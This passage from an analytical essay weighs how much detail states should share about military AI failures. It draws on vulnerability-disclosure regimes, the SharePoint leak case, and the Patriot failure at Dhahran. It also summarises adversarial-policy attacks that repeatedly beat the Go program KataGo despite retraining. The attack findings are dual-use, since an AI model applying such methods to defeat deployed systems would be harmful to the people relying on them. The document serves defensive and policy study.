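A military AI failure could cause a similar conflict. If American and Chinese systems share a base model, a fault that American engineers find in their own system may also be a way to attack the Chinese one. The engineers might want to share the report for safety, while an intelligence agency might want to keep the fault secret and use it as a weapon. Someone in government would have to settle that disagreement before the report could leave the country. The existing process might work, since it already brings the relevant agencies together, but there is no public example of it handling a behavioural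 fault in an AI model.

### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese law gives the government early access to software flaws. Since September 2021, companies that learn of a flaw in their network products have had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also restrict publication before a patch is available and bar people from sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

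Few companies can repair a flaw in 48 hours. If a repair took as long as it does in a typical Zero Day Initiative case, the ministry would know about the flaw for about three months before users were safe. The government has also enforced its claim to early notice. In November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool, to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

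Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced where the reports go in *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They found that the ministry shares them with a national emergency response centre. That centre's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security company that has worked with military hackers. They also found that companies filling in the reporting form are asked for either the place in the code where the flaw can be triggered or a video demonstrating it. Attaching a proof of concept is optional.

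The MSS can thus obtain a flaw's trigger conditions before anyone has repaired the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso did not identify an attack that used a flaw reported under the rule. Microsoft wrote in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that Chinese groups' greater use of unpatched flaws probably reflected the rule's first full year. The timing fits, but Chinese groups were also becoming more capable, and Microsoft did not name any flaw that they had obtained through the rule.

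Some foreign companies may be reporting less than the form requests. The magazine Wired asked six that appeared to be taking part. Two denied giving the authorities any information about unpatched flaws. Most of the others said they had shared only fairly harmless information, and had given it to customers or other governments at the same time.

An older case is better evidence that an intelligence service may interfere with safety information. In 2017, Recorded Future found that China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart but was slow to publish some serious ones that Chinese hackers were using. After the company published its findings, the database's operators changed the dates on many of the late entries. This doesn't prove what happened to later reports, but a sender can't assume that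 a rival's safety office will keep a report to itself.

### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Since 2008, Microsoft has shared details of unpatched flaws with outside companies, including some in China. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security firms technical information before each patch comes out, so that their products can detect attacks as soon as the flaw is public. Members sign confidentiality agreements.

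At least one member broke that agreement. In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows's remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website soon after Microsoft had briefed members. The code contained data from the original researcher's private report. Microsoft investigated and expelled Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese security firm. In 2021, according to press reports, Microsoft also investigated whether a member had leaked information before large-scale attacks on its Exchange email servers, but it never publicly confirmed a leak.

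The 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, followed a similar pattern. In May, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated the flaws at a Berlin hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative. The initiative's Dustin Childs told reporters that Microsoft had briefed MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempted attacks on 7 July and released patches on 8 July. The patches were incomplete, and attackers soon got around them. By late July, the Dutch company Eye Security had counted more than 400 compromised systems, and the victims included the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

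Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation. The dates partly support him, because the first attempts came before the patches, so nobody could have worked out those attacks from the patches. But the contest had publicly announced in May that SharePoint had a serious flaw and had named its general type, so a capable team could have spent seven weeks looking for it. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain SharePoint, though it had no evidence that they were involved in the attacks.

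In August 2025, Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had limited what some members receive. Firms in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, such as China, no longer get proof-of-concept code. They get a more general written description, which Microsoft sends with the patch rather than before it. Microsoft made these changes without expelling the firms or proving which of them, if any, had leaked.

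| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China's rule gives the state flaws before makers repair them | Shown | The text of the rule |
| The MSS can receive those reports | Shown in outline | Cary and Del Rosso's tracing of official partnerships |
| Chinese hackers have used a flaw reported under the rule | Suspected | Microsoft's inference from timing |
| A Chinese MAPP member broke its confidentiality agreement in 2012 | Shown | Microsoft's investigation and the expulsion |
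| A MAPP member enabled the 2021 Exchange attacks | Suspected | Press reports of an investigation |
| A MAPP member enabled the 2025 SharePoint attacks | Suspected | Dates of the briefings and first attacks |

The 2012 case shows that a confidentiality agreement can fail, and the SharePoint case shows how hard it is to prove a leak. Microsoft knew who received its briefings and when, and it could see some of the attacks, yet outsiders still can't tell how the attackers learned of the flaws. A state that suspected a rival of misusing a failure report would usually have less evidence than Microsoft had.

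MAPP also had safeguards that rival armed forces would lack. Microsoft could rewrite its terms or expel a member, and Chinese firms had a commercial reason to stay in the program. An armed force can withhold later reports, but it can't take back one it has already sent.

### Europe's 24-hour duty and the danger of a central store

The European Union has since created its own reporting duty through the Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* notes that the act's early reporting provisions apply 21 months after that date. Since September 2026, makers of products with digital elements have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.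 The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

In October 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the duty would give many government agencies access to a running list of unpatched flaws. They argued that criminals or foreign spies could steal the list and that governments could use it for surveillance.

Hackers have targeted private flaw databases before. In 2015, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had read 185 private entries in its flaw database, 53 of them about severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed most of the severe flaws, but it believed the intruder had used at least one to attack Firefox users. In 2017, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal flaw database in 2013.

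Defenders of the European duty can reply that it covers only flaws that attackers already use, so some attackers know about each flaw before it is reported. The first warning contains little detail, and the 72-hour notification has to give only general information about the flaw. The final law also lets a national team delay passing on a report for security reasons. In exceptional cases, ENISA at first learns little more than that a report exists, which product it concerns and the general nature of the attack.

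These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a flaw that one group is using secretly may still be valuable to many others. By early December 2026 the reporting duty had applied for less than three months, too short to judge how well the safeguards work. A shared store of military AI failures would be a more attractive target than either company's database. It would be safer if it held only categories of failure and their general causes.

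### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Researchers have proposed extending these practices to AI. Dempsey and Grotto, in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, recommended that US policy on vulnerability disclosure explicitly cover AI systems. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, thought that the existing process would need substantial changes. People expect a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get past the filter every time is valuable. Their paper proposed that developers state each model's purpose and limits, so that an independent panel could decide whether an unexpected result counts as a flaw.

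Company policies often exclude the kind of failure that matters most in the case of the Chinese ship. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Coverage was 80% for inputs altered to fool a model, but 17% for hallucinations. A company may reasonably refuse to pay strangers for every false statement its chatbot makes, but a military user who finds that a chatbot repeatedly misreads cargo manifests may then find that the company doesn't treat this as a reportable flaw.

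AI companies seldom seem to share the flaw reports they receive. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 reporting schemes and found "little evidence" that developers published reports or shared them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. They suggest competition is one reason. Companies could still be sharing reports privately, but researchers told them they often had to fill in a separate form for every company concerned. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important AI security measure.

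Longpre and colleagues built a system that lets the person who finds a flaw write one report and send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases. The system keeps no copy by default, because a central collection would attract attackers. The finder chooses the recipients, and a company that receives the report can't stop its competitors from getting it too. The researchers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. A military version would have to work differently, because the person who finds a flaw usually serves in the force that owns the system, and sending the report to a rival without permission would be a crime.

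## Why a reported AI failure can stay exploitable

Software makers can accept publication deadlines because a patch usually ends the danger for everyone who installs it. A military AI system may never get such a patch. Even after its developers retrain it, test it again and update every unit, an opponent may find a slightly different input that causes the same failure. A state that waits for a complete repair before sharing a failure report could wait for as long as the system is in service.

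### What makes a learned system hard to repair

A programmer can usually find the lines that cause an ordinary software error and rewrite them. A learned system's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and nobody can point to the one that makes the invented coastal radar mislabel small vessels in heavy rain. Engineers would instead train the radar further on examples of such cases. That changes numbers the radar also uses to label large vessels in clear weather, so it may get worse at that task. It may also learn little beyond the new examples, and fail again when spray rather than rain hides a vessel's stern.

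The force therefore has to retest everything the radar does, and then update every unit. Lohn and Hoffman point out that this is harder when units have adapted their models to local conditions. A security team can normally tell from the version number which computers still have a flaw, and can check a patch against a digital fingerprint that the maker publishes. If every unit's model is slightly different, one patch may not work on all of them, and the team can't easily tell which units are safe.

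Lohn and Hoffman also give examples of AI flaws that were difficult or expensive to repair. The winner of a competition to make image classifiers resist altered pictures trained its system on more than a billion additional images. Accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled the system more than half the time. OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3, an early language model, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. A repair can also open a new weakness. A defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image may make it easier for them to trick the system into detecting tanks that aren't there, so a user might sensibly refuse the patch.

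These examples date from 2022 or earlier. The one about cost is the most outdated, because developers now routinely correct a model with further training instead of retraining it from scratch. The problem of partial repairs remains more relevant.

Lohn and Hoffman conclude that disclosure should change in three ways. Reports should concentrate on mitigations, which reduce the risk without repairing the model. They should go to a system's users as well as its maker, because users have to decide how much risk to accept. And they should more often include a working attack, so that each user can test their own version. People sometimes keep a flaw secret because no patch exists. The British government, for example, doesn't disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that fixing one flaw in it brings no security benefit. If governments treated AI systems that way, many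 users would never hear about the weaknesses in the systems they use.

This is a good argument for telling a force's own operators early. It is a much weaker argument for telling a rival, because a rival can use advice on working around a fault only if its own system has the same fault. Lohn and Hoffman also consider working attacks fairly safe to share, but they were thinking of laboratory attacks rather than failures that have already happened in the field.

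### Repeated repairs to a Go program

The most complete public record of attempts to repair a learned system comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program, plays better than any human. It looks ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network freely but had no access to its weights. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change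 the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games, and the rule made KataGo only slightly weaker.

When the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, it found a flaw that was much harder to fix. This attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

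People can copy the attacker's method. A Go expert on the research team studied records of the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others have since beaten several Go programs in the same way. The expert's wins may be the closest thing to an experiment on what someone can do with the raw records of an AI failure, although the expert already knew that the flaw existed.

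The researchers told KataGo's developers about the ring flaw in December 2022, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), and the developers began adding ring positions to the program's training. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for the equivalent of another 12 days on 100 graphics processors, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

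Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences:

- **More training on known attacks.** By December 2023, KataGo had had more than twice as much of this training as in May. New attackers still beat it, one of them with an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. The developers added positions from these attacks, and yet another ring attack beat the version of May 2024.
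- **Repeated rounds of attack and repair.** The researchers trained KataGo to beat an attacker, trained the attacker to win again, and repeated this for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat the earlier attackers but not the last one, which had used about a quarter as much computing power as the defended program.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's older design was causing the blind spot. Ring attacks beat the new program too.

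| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits a move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any training on rings | First ring attacker | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| The same | The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | First ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| The same | First ring attacker after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
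| The same | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer program | First ring attacker after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

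The defences did make attacks harder, cutting the separately trained attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack that stays the same takes little computing power. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power over the nine rounds as training KataGo to resist them.

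Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two network designs. In games that started from ring positions, this cut the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. They didn't train a new attacker against their program, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that a new one would succeed more often.

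In a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator said the program now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but he called the underlying problem "still unsolved". He said a person can often grasp the idea of a ring from a few examples, while a network needs examples of so many combinations of shapes that it will always have missed some.

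### What a board game can show about weapons

A Go program should be easier to defend than a military image classifier. KataGo is far better than people at Go, its opponents can only make legal moves, and a program can resist attacks without playing worse in ordinary games. A military image classifier has none of these advantages, so it would be surprising if repairs to one were much more complete than repairs to KataGo.

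However, the cause of KataGo's blind spot may be specific to programs like it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the blind spot comes from learning by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play as it does. A radar trained on recorded data might have different weaknesses, some of which might be easier to fix.

Experiments outside Go have found similar problems. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retrained software agents lost their resistance when they faced a different number of retrained attackers. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and repaired the software of a simulated walking robot over eight rounds. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers were targeting the new defence itself. This was a single run, so it shows that a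 repair can become a target but not how often this happens.

The Go attackers also had a copy of the target to practise on, which a military rival would usually lack. A rival without a copy has only the trigger condition in the failure report, and a repair is most likely to cover that input. Retraining could therefore protect a system quite well against someone who has merely read the report.

Repairing the model gives much less protection against a rival who has captured a unit and can test the repaired version. That rival could use the old report as a starting point, much as researchers built several new adversarial Go programs by training old ones further. The sender therefore has to consider both whether the reported trigger still works and whether the rival is likely to get hold of the system later.

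### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Even a fault that engineers fully understand can kill people before the repair arrives. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Iraqi Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's software used no machine learning. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer handled time.

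After the radar detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and looked for it only in a small area of sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into a form its 24-bit registers couldn't hold exactly. The error was a little under a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth counted, but it added up while the system stayed on. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the total error had reached 0.3433 seconds.

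A Scud moves so fast that a timing error of a third of a second can put the Patriot's range gate hundreds of metres off. According to GAO's figures, the gate was off by 7 metres after one hour of running, 55 metres after eight and 687 metres after 100. After about 20 hours the error reached 137 metres, and the Patriot could no longer track the Scud because it fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

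The Army had been warned two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when the office in Alabama that maintained the Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Israelis had collected the data with recorders attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

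The shift grew in proportion to running time, so a 20% shift after eight hours meant a 50% shift after 20, enough to lose the target. Army officials didn't work this out from the data. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews didn't run their systems for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, they told Patriot users that "very long run times" could affect targeting and that a correction was coming, but didn't say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

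The corrected software reached Dhahran 15 days after the Israeli data arrived. The Army took five days to release it and ten to deliver it, because it had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Crews also had to shut a battery down for at least one or two hours to install new software. Armed forces can now send some updates electronically, but a learned system would need retraining and much wider testing before an update was ready.

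### What Iraq could have done with the warning

If Iraq had intercepted the message of 21 February, it would have learned that Patriots became less accurate the longer they ran. It could have tried to keep crews from switching them off, perhaps by firing a missile every few hours or faking launch preparations, and then launched its real attack. But the message gave no figure for how long a Patriot had to run before the loss of accuracy mattered, and Iraq would have had to guess when a particular battery had last restarted. The Israeli data would have been far more useful, because Iraqi engineers could have used it to calculate that run time, which the Army had not done. GAO does not indicate that Iraq knew about the fault.

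American crews needed the 20-hour figure even more than Iraq did, because they could have reset the clock to zero by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the error to about 55 metres. Iraq would then have gained almost nothing from knowing about the fault except the chance to attack during a restart, and crews could have made that harder by varying the restart times.

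The warning's vague wording therefore hid the danger more from the Army's own crews than from Iraq. Officials told GAO they hadn't thought more detailed guidance was necessary, so secrecy doesn't seem to have been the reason for the vagueness. Even a clearer warning might not have saved the soldiers, because a Patriot can miss a Scud that it is tracking.

GAO's audit became public in February 1992, a year after the new software reached Dhahran. It explains the cause of the failure and gives the size of the error after various running times. Iraq could have used this information during the war, but it was of little use against a battery with the corrected software. The owner of a military AI system may never be able to publish that much as safely.

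### Protection while there is no repair

Restarting a Patriot was an unusually good interim protection because it was quick and removed the trigger completely. Interim protections for AI systems tend to be less reliable. Lohn and Hoffman suggest adding independent sensors, processing inputs before the model receives them, and collecting data in ways that make tampering harder. Users can also stop relying on a system for certain tasks, as phone owners can turn off face recognition.

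A limit on use can work well if operators can recognise the trigger condition. The coastal force could turn off its radar's automatic labels in heavy rain, which would prevent both accidental errors and errors that a rival causes deliberately. But the force would identify vessels more slowly in the rain, and a rival that knew about the limit could choose a wet day to attack. The force couldn't set such a limit if it didn't know the trigger, or if the trigger was something operators wouldn't notice, such as a phrase in a cargo manifest.

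An extra sensor helps if it fails in different conditions from the first. Suppose that in heavy rain the radar mislabels one vessel in 100 and a thermal camera mislabels one in 50. If the errors are independent, both will mislabel one vessel in 5,000. But if the rain that causes the radar's errors also stops the camera from working, the pair may be hardly better than the radar alone. The force also has to buy and install a camera at every site, which could take longer than retraining the radar.

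Commanders can introduce human checks much faster, by giving an order. In the case of the Chinese ship, a late check prevented the boarding because officials went back to the underlying intelligence. Rereading the chatbot's polished report would probably not have revealed the error. The operator of an air-defence system may not have time for such a check. People who have approved hundreds of correct labels may also stop looking closely at the next one.

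More computing time also gives partial protection. KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it needed about 2,400 times as much search to cut the first ring attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences that adapt while an attacker is looking for a weakness. Such defences might help protect a chatbot that an attacker has to query many times, but they would do less against an attacker who practises on a captured copy and approaches the real system only once.

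Interim protection can let a state release a report before the repair is ready, but only if it would still work against someone who had read the report. Restarting the Patriot meets this condition, but requiring operators to double-check low-confidence labels does not, because an attacker who knows the rule can try to cause errors that the system labels with high confidence.

A force that tries out its failure reports on its own testers can check whether a reported failure is still exploitable by also telling them about the protection. The testers should develop new attacks instead of replaying the reported one. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 versions of an attack on six defences and found little overlap between the versions that worked best against each.

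The protection also has to be in place at every unit, or the report will endanger those without it. Interim measures can save the most time at this stage, because an order reaches units faster than new equipment or software. Within a day or so of analysing the Israeli data, the Army could have told every Patriot crew to restart its system regularly, instead of leaving the battery at Dhahran exposed until 26 February. Interim measures could save much more time for an AI failure with no repair in prospect. If the force can't find a protection that its own testers can't defeat, it may have to keep the trigger condition secret until it retires the system.

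## Choosing how much detail to release, and when

A sender that has to keep a trigger condition secret can still send its rival a less detailed report now or a fuller one later. Research on computer security and arms control helps explain when extra detail will benefit the rival's engineers more than an attacker, though both subjects differ from military AI failures in important ways.

### Disclosure in computer security and in war

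In 2004 Peter Swire, an American law professor, published a model meant to show when to follow the common maxim among computer experts that there is "no security through obscurity" and when to follow the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". The model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers, who may learn of a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much they help defenders, who may learn how to repair it.

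| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire concluded that disclosure in a military setting tends to help attackers but not defenders. An army knows who its own people are and can order them to improve a defence, so it doesn't need to publish anything.

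A rival that receives a failure report doesn't fit neatly into this model, because it might attack the sender's system but also has a similar system of its own to protect. If the rival's engineers count as defenders, a notice belongs in the public domain box because it helps neither attackers nor defenders much. The trigger condition belongs under information sharing before the repair and under open source afterwards. Before a repair, the sender needs details that help engineers much more than attackers, and the cause of the failure is often the best candidate.

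Secrecy also protects some systems better than others. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) gave the example of a pit covered with leaves. It works well against an intruder who has never walked down the path, but one who survives will step around it next time and may tell his friends where it is. Hiding a defence therefore helps less if attackers have tried before, learn a lot from each attempt or share what they learn. All three apply to firewalls. When Swire wrote, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers.

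A weapon that fights only in a major war is more like the pit, so the conditions that trigger its failures are worth keeping secret, while a drone that the rival jams every week is more like the firewall. Swire added that a defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks, so even an experienced attacker has to start learning again. For the same reason, a force that often replaces its software could share old reports more freely, provided its testers have checked that the new version doesn't have the old fault.

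### How openness can expose a weakness

Arms control negotiators have long faced a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons because the monitoring that would prove compliance would also reveal military secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another has to decide whether to make a deal with it. Monitoring must give a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it. But more intrusive monitoring teaches the monitoring state how to fight the other one, and at some point the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the deal. Openness therefore has a maximum as well as a minimum, and the maximum depends on what each side could get by breaking the deal. If those two amounts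 add up to more than the deal's total benefits, no way of dividing the benefits will satisfy both sides.

Suppose a deal needs a 60% chance of detecting cheating, but any inspections that give more than a 40% chance would also make an attack worthwhile. Then no level of inspection would work, even though both states would be better off with a deal. If inspections didn't make an attack more attractive, some level of inspection would always be enough.

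Of the cases studied, Britain's between the world wars is the closest to a failure report, because the secret was a weakness. The Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials also worried that France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, might stop believing in the guarantee if it learned of the shortages. A state that admits a failure to a rival may similarly alarm allies who depend on the failed system.

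A state can look guilty when it is hiding something else. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003, but it had obstructed inspections that would have revealed how Saddam Hussein's bodyguards protected him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Gaps in a failure report can invite the same suspicion, as those in Iran's account of Flight PS752 did.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the trade-off in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that the United States couldn't accept them either. They later devised a sensor for one Soviet factory to show whether a missile leaving it was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles made there.

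A sender could design a failure report on the same principle, so that it helps the rival test for a fault without revealing anything else. In the example of the coastal radar with six conditions, someone who knew the cause still had 256 combinations to try. The sender could supply simulated test cases for all 256 without marking the one that had made its own radar fail. The rival's engineers could run the whole set on their radar, while an attacker would learn little beyond what he could work out from the cause. The sender would have to build the cases from scratch, because real recordings would reveal how its radar works.

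Coe and Vaynman studied limits on weapons, where a state has to be open enough to prove it is not cheating. A failure report doesn't have to prove compliance, so it can be useful with much less detail. But Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness, and warn that such reports may allow unintended inferences about what a state has left out.

### What a rival can do with each level

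The table applies these ideas to the five detail levels. The last column assumes that the sender wants to help its rival avoid accidents.

| Detail level | Use for safety | Use for attack | When to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Calms a crisis and may prompt a general check | Little, unless it confirms a deception or fits a pattern | Within hours, if the rival has seen the incident |
| Category | Lets both sides count failures and decide what to test | Shows which kind of error to look for | In periodic batches |
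| Cause | Lets engineers look for the same weakness in their own system | Narrows the search for a trigger | Before repair only if it barely helps the sender's own testers |
| Trigger condition | Lets engineers reproduce the failure on a similar system | Provides a way to cause the failure | After repair, or behind a protection that works against someone who knows the trigger |
| Raw records | Let the rival check the explanation and find faults the sender missed | Help an attacker build a substitute and measure the sensor's limits | Usually after the system has retired |

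The cause level is the hardest to judge, because a cause can be described broadly or narrowly. "Too few examples of small vessels in bad weather" gives an attacker much less useful information than "no examples of fishing boats in fog". The sender can often broaden the description until it no longer singles out a few conditions. The rival's engineers then have more to test, but they can test their own radar far more easily than an attacker can test the sender's.

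### A rule for choosing a level

A sender could compare detail levels by estimating what each would gain and lose. The rule here is an illustration rather than an established method, and all its numbers are invented. For each detail level d, calculate:

p · f(d) · H − (1 − r) · x(d) · L

The sender chooses the level with the highest result.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the rival's system has the flaw and would cause an accident | 0.1 |
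| f(d) | Share of that risk that the report removes | Depends on d |
| H | Harm to the sender from such an accident | 100 |
| r | Chance that the rival finds the sender's flaw anyway | 0.1 |
| x(d) | Added chance that somebody exploits the flaw | Depends on d |
| L | Sender's loss if they do | 200 |

If releasing the cause of a failure before repairing it removes half the accident risk, the sender gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. If the release also adds a 2% chance of exploitation, the sender loses 0.9 × 0.02 × 200 = 3.6, which leaves a net gain of 1.4. The next table compares three levels of detail before and after a repair.

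| Detail level | f | x before repair | Result before repair | x after repair | Result after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cause | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.001 | 4.82 |
| Trigger condition | 0.7 | 0.3 | −47 | 0.005 | 6.1 |

With these numbers, the sender should release the cause before the repair and the trigger condition after it. Releasing the trigger condition prevents only slightly more accidents than releasing the cause, because engineers who know the cause can already find most of the problem. But releasing the trigger condition before the repair is 15 times as likely to lead to an attack.

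The rule leaves out the calming effect of a report, so it undervalues notices sent after an incident. A sender that expects a notice to prevent retaliation should send it regardless of the table.

Waiting for the repair also loses some of the benefit of releasing the cause. If the repair takes one year, the rival's system will stay in service for five, and the accident risk is the same every year, waiting loses a fifth of the benefit and the result falls from 4.82 to 3.82. That is still better than the 1.4 from releasing the cause at once. Waiting remains better unless the repair takes more than about 3.4 years, and that limit is higher if a slow repair would give attackers more time to exploit an immediate release.

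Many AI failures are never completely repaired, but an interim protection can affect the calculation in much the same way as a repair. If a protection cut the risk of exploitation to a tenth, the result for releasing the trigger condition would rise from −47 to 1.6. The result for releasing the cause would be higher, at 4.64, so the sender would have little reason to release more detail than that.

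### Whether the rival would find the flaw anyway

Releasing the trigger condition before the repair would break even only if r, the chance that the rival finds the flaw without help, reached about 0.88. It would beat releasing the cause only if r reached about 0.96. Published one-year estimates for ordinary software run from about 6% to 20%. Officials who favour disclosure may argue that a capable rival will find the flaw anyway. Their argument is stronger for a flaw in an open base model that thousands of people search with AI tools, where r might come much closer to these thresholds.

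Even a high r may not justify disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that defenders, like attackers, may acquire knowledge without anyone publishing it. A rival that finds the flaw in the sender's radar may think to check its own, in which case the report prevents fewer accidents. If the rival always did so, the harm prevented and the expected loss would shrink by the same factor, and r would no longer affect whether to release anything. Releasing the trigger condition would prevent 7 units of harm for every 60 of expected loss, however likely the rival was to find the flaw. In practice, the rival would probably check its own radar only some of the time, because a team looking for ways to attack a foreign radar may never talk to the engineers who maintain its own.

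Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication most helps those who could use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. China or the United States may be capable enough to discover it on their own. A smaller state or an armed group that gets the report second-hand might fit the description better. Estimates of x and L should therefore include everyone the rival might pass the report to and anyone who might steal it.

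### The value of a rival's flaw

A sender may want the rival's system to stay flawed, perhaps because the rival's missiles would then miss in a war. If leaving a flaw in place is worth V to the sender, each result falls by a further p · f(d) · V. When V is 30, the result drops to 0.35 for the notice before the repair and to −0.1 for the cause, so the sender should send only the notice. The two levels are equally good when V is 20.

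After the repair, releasing the trigger condition still scores higher than releasing the cause when V is 30 (4.0 against 3.32). But if V is greater than H, the sender is better off leaving the rival's flaw in place, so it should release nothing that would help correct it, even when its own system is safe.

In a later article about software, Swire drew a similar distinction, between an organisation's security and competitive motives for keeping information secret, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. The distinction is useful for military reports too, because repairing the sender's own system weakens the security motive but not the wish to keep the rival's system faulty.

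### Inputs that nobody can measure well

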